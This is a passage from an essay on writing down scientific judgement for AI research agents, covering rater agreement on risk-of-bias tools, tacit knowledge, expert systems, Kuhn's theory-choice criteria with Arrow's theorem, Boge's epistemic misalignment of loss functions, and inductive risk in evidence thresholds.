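The evidence on GRADE is more encouraging. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers applied it to three systematic reviews, and their agreement on the overall rating, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 where it could be calculated. *The GRADE approach is reproducible* (Mustafa and colleagues, 2013) used raters who had first completed two training exercises. On a similar scale, agreement between two raters was about 0.3 when they went by general impression and about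 0.7 when they followed GRADE. So a written procedure can improve considerably on unaided judgement, at least among people who have trained with it.

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, attribute the poor agreement between raters using RoB 2 to the tool's complexity, and offer a simpler alternative. Raters using ROBUST-RCT first record what happened, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, and then judge how much bias this could have caused. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, report a kappa of 0.49 among human assessors using ROBUST-RCT, before they discussed their answers.

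Some of that simplicity came from leaving things out. The draft had a core question about whether researchers had analysed participants in their assigned groups. Four of the first five junior reviewers to try the question got it wrong, so the panel dropped it, covered part of the problem under missing data and made another part optional. The experts themselves were substantially divided over whether 10 of the 29 candidate items they surveyed concerned bias at all.

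### Language models as raters

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared verdicts from four early-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, with human verdicts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.06–0.13 on RoB 2 and 0.27–0.39 on the simpler original tool. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect rater would get a low score against inconsistent human verdicts.

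The result also depends on which human verdicts the model is compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers reassessed 46 trials from Cochrane reviews, and their verdicts differed significantly from the published ones. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with Cochrane's overall verdicts more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

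Models do better when the answer is stated in the text. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites an earlier study that found over 85% accuracy on a modified version of the original tool, which relies on finding explicit statements. Accuracy was as low as 57% on some RoB 2 domains.

People also agree more when they only have to describe what happened. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, labelled the steps in research agents' logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. On a sample of 25 logs, human annotators agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with a language model 95.7% of the time. An expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own, which probably improved agreement. A developer can therefore expect more consistent answers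 to "did the agent test this hypothesis?" than to "was the test good enough?"

### Agreement on preferences

If scientific norms are clearer than human preferences, people should agree more when applying those norms than when judging which answer they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic's researchers and its paid labellers agreed about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26. Both are higher than the kappa of 0.16 for RoB 2.

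The comparison is rough. Choosing between two answers can be easy if one is plainly bad, while RoB 2 has three verdicts. Kappa in its basic form also treats "low" against "some concerns" as complete disagreement, and OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The figures don't prove that preferences are clearer than research standards, but they do count against assuming that research standards are clearer.

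A different advantage of written standards is that raters' answers show what they disagree about, which two labellers' choices do not. When two raters disagree about the tutoring trial, they can see that they disagree about the private tutors, and can look for more information or write a rule for the next such case, as the cannabis reviewers did.

### Why instructions run out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given tilt, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. They do this without knowing the rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. But an engineer could program a robot to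 use it, so knowledge that is tacit in people might still be written down for a machine.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. *The TEA Set* (1974) reported that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that built a working laser had all been in contact with people who already had one, and some laboratories failed even with such contact. The length of certain electrical leads was important, but builders didn't at first know to mention it.

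Someone could write down the length of a lead once they knew it mattered, and the cannabis reviewers produced similar instructions in their 40 hours. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes such details from knowledge people gain only by living in a community, such as how to drive in a particular city's traffic. He doubts that anyone can put this second kind into rules, because the right action depends on a changing social context. Deciding what counts as a serious flaw in a trial may partly depend on such knowledge, since the answer changes as a field's methods improve.

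Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and believes this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. RoB 2 has the same difficulty. Its guidance on private tutors tells raters to answer yes only if they have evidence or "strong reason to believe" that the trial caused the problem, so raters have to interpret "strong".

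Wittgenstein accepted that rules can be useful. People with similar training mostly apply a rule in the same way without needing to interpret it, which may be why raters agree fairly well on whether a trial was properly randomised. This means their agreement comes partly from training, so a developer who puts the text of RoB 2 into a model's instructions can't assume that the model will apply it as trained reviewers do. Code avoids the problem of interpretation, but only after someone has replaced "strong reason" with something a program can check.

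### Putting experts' knowledge into rules

AI researchers began trying to write scientific judgement into programs in the 1960s. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi started DENDRAL in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Ríos-García and colleagues describe how the program generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that didn't fit. Its rules were explicit, so a chemist could inspect every step.

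The chemists could not just dictate these rules, so the programmers had to draw them out over many sessions, often by showing a chemist a wrong answer and asking what the program had missed. The rules worked well for the families of molecules they covered, and laboratories still use expert systems built the same way.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, eight specialists who didn't know which recommendations came from the program judged 65% of its treatments acceptable. None of the human prescribers scored above 62.5%. So explicit rules could match experts on a judgement that the experts disagreed about. But MYCIN never entered routine use, and it couldn't handle illnesses that its rules didn't cover. As later expert systems grew, their builders found it slow and expensive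 to collect new rules and keep the old ones consistent.

These programs are evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, because patient questioning turned much expert judgement into rules. But they succeeded on narrow problems where someone had already decided which answers were possible and which facts mattered. RoB 2 raters, by contrast, have to decide which facts matter in trials the tool's designers never saw.

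### Learning what nobody wrote down

Defenders of language models can reply that this history no longer matters, because a model learns from examples and doesn't need stated rules. Collins's own work partly supports this. He argues that a person can learn to talk like an expert by talking with experts for long enough, without ever practising the skill. In 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about gravitational waves. Seven of nine expert judges couldn't tell which was the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was. A language model, which trains on far more expert writing than anyone could read, might acquire judgement in the same way.

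The model would also learn the mistakes in that writing. Minozzi (2022) found that many published reviews had applied RoB 2 to whole studies, although its designers meant it for single results. Training on expert verdicts doesn't avoid the problem, because experts agree so little in their RoB 2 judgements that someone has to choose which of them the model should imitate. Some laboratory knowledge, like the length of the laser's leads, may not be in any text until someone realises that it matters.

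Even if the model learned good judgement, the norm would no longer be explicit. A developer could measure how often the model agrees with experts, but couldn't read the standard it applies the way a chemist could read DENDRAL's, or correct one mistaken clause.

The DENDRAL team's later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules from example spectra and wrote them out for chemists to check. Nobody can yet extract a language model's whole standard of judgement in this form. But a developer can make the model answer the signalling questions and quote the trial report before it gives a verdict, as RoB 2 already requires of people. A reader could then check the facts about the private tutors, even if they couldn't see how much those facts affected the verdict.

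## Criteria for good theories and the aims behind them

A flawless trial could show that tutoring raised test scores without showing why. To explain the result, a research agent would have to choose between theories. Scientists have no tool like RoB 2 for making that choice, but most of them accept a short list of criteria.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), named five features of a good scientific theory:

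- **Accuracy:** what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories on related matters.
- **Scope:** its consequences extend far beyond the facts it was first meant to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to connections they had missed.

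Kuhn regarded these criteria as standard and agreed that they are vital when a new theory challenges an established one. But he held that they guide scientists' choice without dictating it. Two scientists can accept all five criteria, look at the same evidence and rationally choose different theories.

One reason is that each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centred theory needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy's earth-centred theory needed two. By that measure, Copernicus's theory was simpler. But astronomers spent their time calculating where a planet would be on a given date, and that took about the same amount of work with either theory.

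The criteria can also conflict. The physics of Copernicus's day relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds move slowly across the sky, so consistency favoured Ptolemy. Accuracy did not favour Copernicus until Kepler revised his system, more than 60 years after Copernicus's death. Even a single criterion can favour both sides. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, hardly addressed those weights. But it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which facts mattered more.

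A specification writer can make a criterion more precise by splitting it into parts. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, suggests replacing "simplicity" in the astronomers' case with two criteria, the amount of mathematical apparatus and the amount of calculation. Each is clear, but someone must now decide how much weight to give each one.

Scientific papers don't help much with that decision. Mizrahi (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, searched large collections of scientific texts and found that scientists seldom mention such criteria explicitly when they discuss models, theories and hypotheses. A language model that learns from those texts would be trained on many theories that scientists chose, but few statements of how they weighed the alternatives.

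### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. He meant that there are many acceptable algorithms, each weighting the criteria differently, and no way to single out the right one. Okasha points out that the conclusion could also mean that no acceptable algorithm exists. He takes this possibility seriously because of a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

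Suppose three theories could explain why tutoring works. The table shows how they rank on three of Kuhn's criteria.

| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: skilled tutors find out what each pupil has misunderstood | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: tutored pupils get more hours of practice | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C: attention from an adult makes pupils more confident | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

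Theory A fits the scores best, but it needs a separate quantity for each tutor's skill. Theory B needs only the number of hours. Theory C fits the scores worst, but it also explains why tutored pupils missed fewer days of school.

An obvious rule is to prefer the theory that does better on most of the criteria. A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. The rule therefore places A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it cannot rank the three. An agent that compared the theories two at a time, keeping the winner each time, would end up with whichever theory it considered last.

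The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the same pattern among three voters. Okasha's idea is to treat each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Arrow's four conditions for a reasonable voting rule then become conditions for choosing theories:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
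- **Weak Pareto:** if one theory beats another on every criterion, it also beats it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third theory ranks.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always decides the overall order whenever it favours one theory over another.

Each condition seems reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails because it sometimes ranks the options in a circle. Another rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. All three theories then score 3. But if C fell behind A on simplicity, A would score 4 and B would still score 3. This violates the independence condition, because A would move ahead of B even though the two compare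 as before on every criterion.

Someone who cares most about evidence might drop the condition against dictators, let accuracy decide, and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that if there are several other criteria, someone has to decide which breaks ties first. His more serious objection is that real data contain errors, so the rule encourages overfitting. Cross-validation can reduce this, but the rule would still choose a far more complicated theory for a tiny gain in accuracy.

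### Scores that can be traded off

When there are only two theories to choose between, majority voting meets all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples are choices of this kind, but Okasha notes that many scientific choices involve more than two theories. If pupils with more tutoring have higher scores, for instance, the tutoring may raise the scores, high scores may lead parents to pay for tutoring, or wealth may increase both.

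Okasha thinks the best solution is to use more information than a ranking contains, an idea he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking can show that theory B is simpler than theory A, but not whether B is simpler by enough to make up for its lower accuracy. Measuring each criterion more exactly is not enough by itself, because the rule also needs a way to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another.

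Statisticians already use such rules. The Akaike criterion takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, after the researcher has fitted the model to them as closely as possible, and subtracts 1 for each adjustable quantity. Suppose this logarithm is −120 for a model of the tutoring data with three adjustable quantities and −100 for a model with thirty. Their scores are −123 and −130, so the criterion selects the smaller model. If the larger model fitted better, with a logarithm of −90, its score would be −120 and the criterion would select it instead. The larger model ranks first on fit and last on simplicity in both cases, so a rule that used only rankings would have to choose the same model each time.

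Bayes' rule avoids Arrow's result in a similar way, because the prior and the likelihood are both numbers. The criteria don't need to share a unit. If accuracy and scope each have a scale with a true zero, an agent can compare percentage differences between theories. A rule that multiplies the two scores would favour a theory with 10% less scope and 15% more accuracy than its rival, since 0.90 × 1.15 is 1.035.

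This solution brings back Kuhn's problem of too many algorithms. Another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, has a penalty for each adjustable quantity that grows with the amount of data. For 400 pupils, the penalty is about 3, compared with 1 under the Akaike criterion. The two models would then score −129 and about −180, so the smaller one would win even in the case where the Akaike criterion favours the larger. Statisticians have good arguments for both rules.

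Many scientific criteria, such as fruitfulness, also have no natural numerical scale, so nobody can put a number on how fruitful the confidence theory is. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga raises this objection, and Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that comparable scores are available in some parts of science but not in others.

### Limits on the possible rankings

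The philosopher Michael Morreau argues that a rule for choosing between given theories doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings. If theory B has fewer adjustable quantities than theory A, no experiment could have made A simpler, although other data might have made either theory more accurate. The rule therefore needs to handle only one simplicity ranking, and Arrow's original theorem doesn't apply.

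Okasha accepts this criticism but replies that Arrow's assumption was stronger than necessary. Mathematicians have since proved versions of the theorem for many smaller sets of rankings. Morreau, who knew of such results, examined a simplified model of science he called Toy Science in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) and found that some of these versions do apply to it.

Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, shows that when one of the rankings is fixed, some rules do meet Arrow's other three conditions, so Morreau's escape works. But under any such rule, every set of three theories contains at least one pair whose order is decided by a single criterion. This is milder than having one criterion decide everything, but a specification writer would still have to justify letting that criterion alone decide that pair.

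### Grades in place of rankings

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion, using one scale that runs from poor to excellent. Grades require less precision than numbers but contain more information than rankings. A rule called Majority Judgment, which its inventors designed for ranking wines and political candidates, then combines them. Boyer-Kassem imagines how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two theories of the planets:

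| Theory | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Majority Judgment first compares the middle grades. Both theories have a middle grade of "good", so the rule next compares the grades on either side, and Ptolemy wins because his are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. The astronomer therefore still has to choose the weights, which decide the result in this example.

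Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades meet eight reasonable conditions. Majority Judgment is the only one that also limits the effect of grading errors when the criteria conflict. But it uses the middle grade as the overall grade. With equal weights, a theory that is bad on accuracy but very good on simplicity and scope gets "very good" overall and beats a theory that is good on all three. An agent using this rule could therefore recommend a theory that contradicts the data. Boyer-Kassem mentions that scientists might rank theories by accuracy first and apply the rule only to ties, which would prevent this.

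A developer who uses several graders must also choose the order in which to combine their grades. In one of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three graders mark a theory on three criteria:

| Grader | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Second | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Third | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |

Two of the three graders give the theory "fair" overall, so combining the grades by grader gives a final grade of "fair". But the middle grades on the three criteria are "good", "good" and "fair", so combining by criterion gives "good". If the final grade were used as a training reward, the reward would depend on which way the software combined the grades.

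### What a specification has to supply

The instruction "prefer accurate, simple theories with broad scope" doesn't specify what an agent should do when those criteria conflict. To make it usable, the developer has to define a measure for each criterion, decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, and choose a rule for combining them. If nobody can defend a particular trade-off, the developer can have the agent report how well each theory meets each criterion and leave the ranking to the reader.

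Choosing between theories doesn't always require weighting the criteria. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* points out that if one theory beats its rivals on every criterion, scientists with different priorities will all choose it. It gives the example of Newton's physics, which was better in every respect than the earlier physics of Descartes. A program could check for such cases once the measures exist. The three theories of tutoring are not such a case, since each comes first on one criterion.

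Kuhn saw an advantage in scientists weighting the criteria differently. A new theory may turn out to be wrong, so a community that pursues several theories spreads the risk. Thousands of research agents with the same specification could lose this advantage by all pursuing the same theory. A developer could vary how agents weight the criteria, provided each agent reports the weights it used.

### What the criteria are for

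The choice of weights would be less arbitrary if scientists knew what the criteria were meant to achieve. Kuhn called the criteria values. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to this word because people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, which suggests that scientists are free to choose their criteria. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that the norms of scientific method should be reliable ways of reaching the truth. He finds no such basis for the norms in Kuhn's account, but he accepts that scientists still need judgement to decide which norms matter most in each case.

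Philosophers also disagree about whether truth is the aim. The table shows what four proposed aims would mean for the tutoring research.

| Aim of science | The research succeeds when |
|---|---|
| Truth | The agent's account of why tutoring works is true, or close to true |
| Knowledge | The account is true and the evidence for it is good enough that this isn't luck |
| Understanding | Someone can explain why tutoring works and what would happen if it were done differently |
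| Accurate prediction of what people can observe | The forecasts of test scores are right, whatever the theory says about causes nobody can observe |

A theory can meet one of these aims without meeting another. A lucky guess may be true without being knowledge. A theory can also help people understand something even though parts of it are false, as when physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points with no size. Bas van Fraassen defended a version of the last aim in *The Scientific Image* (1980), arguing that scientists can accept a theory without believing what it says about things nobody can observe. In his view, simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use a theory but not to think it true.

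The aim can help decide the weights. Statisticians usually justify the Akaike criterion as a way to choose the model that will best predict new data, and the Bayesian information criterion as a way to find the true model when it is among the candidates. A developer who knows which the school district needs has a reason to choose one rule over the other.

### Boge's two levels of misalignment

Boge (2026), in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, uses the aims of science to judge what AI systems learn to do. He distinguishes final values, which scientists seek for their own sake, from instrumental values, which they seek as a means to something else. His candidates for final values are truth, knowledge and understanding, and he treats Kuhn's criteria as instrumental. Simplicity, for example, usually aids understanding because people struggle to grasp complicated theories.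 But it is not essential, since the complicated Standard Model of particle physics has improved understanding more than Newton's simpler laws.

Boge thinks that which final value comes first depends on the project. A project that looks for new phenomena should aim at knowledge, while one that tries to explain them should aim at understanding. A machine-learning system's objective should therefore match the final value of the project that uses it. This objective is usually a loss function, a formula that measures how far the system's output is from the desired output. Training adjusts the system to reduce this loss.

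A mismatch can arise in two ways. In level one misalignment, researchers knowingly give up the project's final value and train the system on an instrumental one. In level two misalignment, they mistakenly believe the objective serves the final value.

### AlphaFold2

Boge's example of level one is AlphaFold2, which predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists usually divide the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the shape, how a protein folds so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 answers only the last one.

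Its design reflects this. One part of the system compares related proteins from different species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The system uses such clues to build a map of how the positions relate, and another part turns the map into a three-dimensional shape. The main term of the loss function measures the average distance between the predicted and actual atom positions, as seen from many viewpoints. Other terms concern geometry or the recovery of evolutionary information. No term rewards the system for representing how the protein folds.

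If the aim of research on protein folding is to understand the mechanism, this loss function is misaligned. Boge gives three reasons not to worry much:

- The predictions have given biologists knowledge of protein structures, which is valuable in itself.
- Predicting a structure from a sequence is a research problem of its own, and for that problem the loss function is well chosen.
- AlphaFold2 may have learned something about the mechanism anyway.

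The last reason rests on an experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov, which Boge describes. They gave AlphaFold2 a single sequence, with no related proteins to compare, and a candidate structure that might be wrong. AlphaFold2's confidence closely tracked how near the candidate was to the real structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, which measures how well a shape suits a given sequence. Boge accepts that this information may be hard to extract and would still not be a full mechanism.

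Boge's second reason reveals a problem with his classification. AlphaFold2 is misaligned if the project is to understand protein folding, but well aligned if the project is to predict structures. Researchers who disagree about the project's boundaries will therefore also disagree about whether it is misaligned. A developer can avoid this dispute by writing the project's aim into the specification before choosing the loss function.

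### The autoencoders

The example of level two comes from particle physics. Physicists wanted to find unusual collisions that might be signs of unknown physics, without specifying in advance what those signs would look like. They used autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images should rebuild ordinary images well and unusual ones badly, so a large error would mark an image as an anomaly.

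The physicists trained autoencoders on simulated images of jets, which are cone-shaped sprays of particles, and early results were promising. But when Finke and colleagues (2021), whose study Boge describes, swapped which images counted as ordinary and which as anomalous, the autoencoder could no longer detect the anomalies.

The images that earlier studies had used as anomalies were more complex than the normal ones, with more bright pixels and more structure. An autoencoder trained on the simpler images had trouble rebuilding the complex ones, so it seemed to detect anomalies. But when trained on the complex images, it could rebuild the simple ones too, so they no longer stood out as anomalies. The autoencoder was responding to an image's complexity, whether or not the image was unusual.

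Finke and colleagues traced the problem to the loss function, which averaged the squared errors of the pixels. Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 10 and twenty with brightness 0.5. Leaving out the bright pixel adds 10², or 100, to the total squared error, while leaving out all twenty dim pixels adds only 20 × 0.5², or 5. Training therefore pushed the autoencoder to concentrate on bright pixels, even though a sign of new physics could be in the dim ones.

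### Why only the inadvertent kind is daunting

Boge finds only level two misalignment daunting. The biologists who use AlphaFold2 know that it doesn't explain folding, so they can look for the explanation elsewhere. The physicists, however, thought they had an anomaly detector, and their successful tests gave them no reason to look for a fault. Researchers in that position can pursue a mistaken line of research for a long time.

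The argument is convincing for a single project, but deliberate choices can do harm when a whole field makes them. Thais and colleagues cite evidence that AI adoption narrows fields towards problems where AI makes measurable progress. If every group of protein researchers sensibly chose to work on prediction, knowing what it was giving up, few would be left to study how proteins fold, even though nobody had decided that the field should neglect that question.

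The inadvertent kind is also fairly easy to find if someone designs a test for it. Finke and colleagues exposed the fault by swapping two existing sets of images. A specification could require a similar test before anyone relies on a system's results. For an anomaly detector, the test would include anomalies both simpler and more complex than the ordinary images.

### Whether understanding is the aim of science

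Thais and colleagues are much less willing than Boge to let the aim of science vary, because they think understanding is the one aim that unites all its fields. They say an oracle that always gave correct predictions "would not actually be doing science", because its predictions might not reflect the real causes. They base their norm of intelligibility on this view.

A good argument for valuing understanding is that it helps people predict what will happen in new situations. Suppose a system predicts test scores perfectly in schools like those in its data. It may rely on the fact that schools with tutoring also have richer parents, and it would then fail if the district offered tutoring to poorer pupils. Someone who understands why tutoring works would be more likely to foresee this failure. But someone who thinks science aims at prediction can accept this argument, because understanding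 here is a means to better predictions.

An oracle that also correctly predicted the effects of any change to the programme, such as larger groups or fewer hours, could answer many of the "what if" questions that Thais and colleagues associate with understanding. The district could then choose the best programme without anyone knowing why it was best. Thais and colleagues would say that the scientific work was unfinished, whereas someone who values only prediction would say that nothing useful was missing. More data can't settle this, because they disagree about what would count as finishing the work.

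The history of science is also evidence against science having a single aim. Physicists discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough, but they had no satisfactory explanation until 1957. Philosophers who take knowledge to be the aim can count the discovery as a success from the start. Those who favour understanding can reply that it was important because it gave physicists something to explain. That reply is hard to refute, but it would allow almost any discovery to count as a step towards understanding.

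Part of the dispute may be about words. Some of the philosophers Boge cites regard understanding as a special kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of why something happens, while others deny this. Thais and colleagues also restrict their argument to fundamental science, which they define as research oriented towards understanding. Their claim about the aim of fundamental science is therefore close to true by definition, and it gives no guidance for research that mainly serves prediction or practical use.

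Boge's view that the aim depends on the project is easier to defend and more useful to a developer. If the school district only needs to forecast next year's scores, its agent can put accuracy on new pupils first and will probably choose theory A. If the district wants to train its own tutors, the agent should look for an explanation that the trainers can use, even if that explanation forecasts slightly less accurately. The agent might still choose theory A, because it at least implies that the trainers should find out what each pupil has misunderstood. The agent can't work out the district's aim from the test scores, so the district has to specify it.

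## How much evidence is enough

An agent can compare theories well and still not know when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the theory were wrong, which is easiest to see when mistakes can injure people.

Suppose a regulator uses an AI system to screen new chemicals. The system reads each chemical's laboratory results and estimates the probability that the chemical is harmless at the dose people would receive. Someone then has to decide what probability is high enough.

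### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, accepting the hypothesis has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose the chemical is a preservative for baby food, and approving a toxic preservative would be nine times as bad as banning a harmless one. If we assign these errors losses of 9 and 1, the threshold for approval is a 0.9 probability that the preservative is harmless. A probability of 0.8 is too low, because approving the preservative would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and banning it would have an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

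Suppose the same chemical is a possible drug for a fatal disease, and the only question is whether to keep it for another round of tests. Those tests would probably reveal any toxicity, while dropping a harmless drug could lead to deaths. If dropping a harmless drug is nine times as bad as keeping a toxic one, the threshold is 0.1 and the chemical passes easily on the same evidence. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so values of 900 and 100 give the same threshold as 9 and 1.

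### Rudner's argument

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they accept or reject it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, and therefore on ethics. He noted that people would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk, a term used by Carl Hempel.

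Rudner thought the usual arguments that science involves values were too weak. One is that values influence which problems scientists study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the research. Another is that scientists have personal biases, but a perfect scientist would not let them affect the work. Even a perfect scientist would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough.

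A fixed significance threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says the usual levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification". If a developer tells the screening system to use 5% for every chemical, the system will apply the same standard to chemicals in baby food and in belt buckles, although nobody has argued that mistakes would be equally serious in both.

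Rudner concluded that scientists should be precise about their value judgements, because judgements made unconsciously or haphazardly are not under scientific control. His view implies that a developer should state in the system's specification how serious it would be to accept a false hypothesis and how serious it would be to reject a true one.

### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued instead that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report only their probabilities. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The doctor needs more certainty than the vet, so no single verdict suits both, and the doctor's standard would be too strict for the vet. A scientist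 who tells both of them the probability that the batch is safe lets each make the right decision. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people rely on it in many decisions, and being wrong does more harm in some than in others.

On this view, the screening system would report a probability of 0.8, and the regulator and the drug developer would each apply their own threshold. Proper scoring rules suit this arrangement because they reward a forecaster for stating its real belief, regardless of how anyone uses the forecast.

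Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which again requires a decision about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He still counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also admitted that science doesn't look like this in practice, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

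Jeffrey's reply is convincing for a forecaster that states its degree of belief, because the forecaster can say 0.8 without first establishing that 0.8 is correct. But someone still has to decide whether the forecasts are reliable enough to use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons that go beyond Rudner's argument. The required format can be one such reason. If a form allows only "low", "medium" or "high" hazard, a system whose estimate falls near a boundary must either overstate or understate the hazard.

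### Cut-offs inside the data

Value judgements can also enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Researchers gave rats one of three doses or none for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates.

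Someone who reads a borderline slide can miss a tumour or see one that isn't there. Missing tumours makes dioxin look safer and can lead to weak regulation, while seeing too many can lead to needless regulation. In the 1990s, an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

The same problem affects a system that outputs only probabilities, because it learns what "toxic" means from labels. Suppose 4% of chemicals of a certain type are toxic under strict labels, which count only clear tumours, and 15% are toxic under lenient labels, which also count borderline growths. A system trained on the strict labels would give a new chemical of this type a 0.96 probability of being harmless, and one trained on the lenient labels would give it 0.85. Both are perfectly calibrated against their own labels, but the baby-food regulator, whose threshold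 is 0.9, would approve the chemical using the first system and ban it using the second. The labels in EDB-Bio contain cut-offs too, though with less at stake.

The developer could train the system to predict the measurements themselves, such as the share of animals with each grade of growth, so that users can choose their own cut-off. The system could also predict how each of several pathologists would read the slides, which would show users where the pathologists disagree. But someone would still have chosen the grades, the species and the length of the study.

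The choice of model raises the same issue. Animal tests usually use high doses, so the system has to estimate what happens at low ones. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes tumours in 20% of rats. A model that draws a straight line from there down to zero predicts tumours in 0.2% of rats at a dose of 1 unit, while a model that treats doses up to 5 units as safe predicts none. If people respond as rats do, the two predictions differ by 2,000 cases per million people exposed. Toxicologists disagree about which kind of model suits certain carcinogens. Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves such a choice open, scientists should consider which mistake would be worse.

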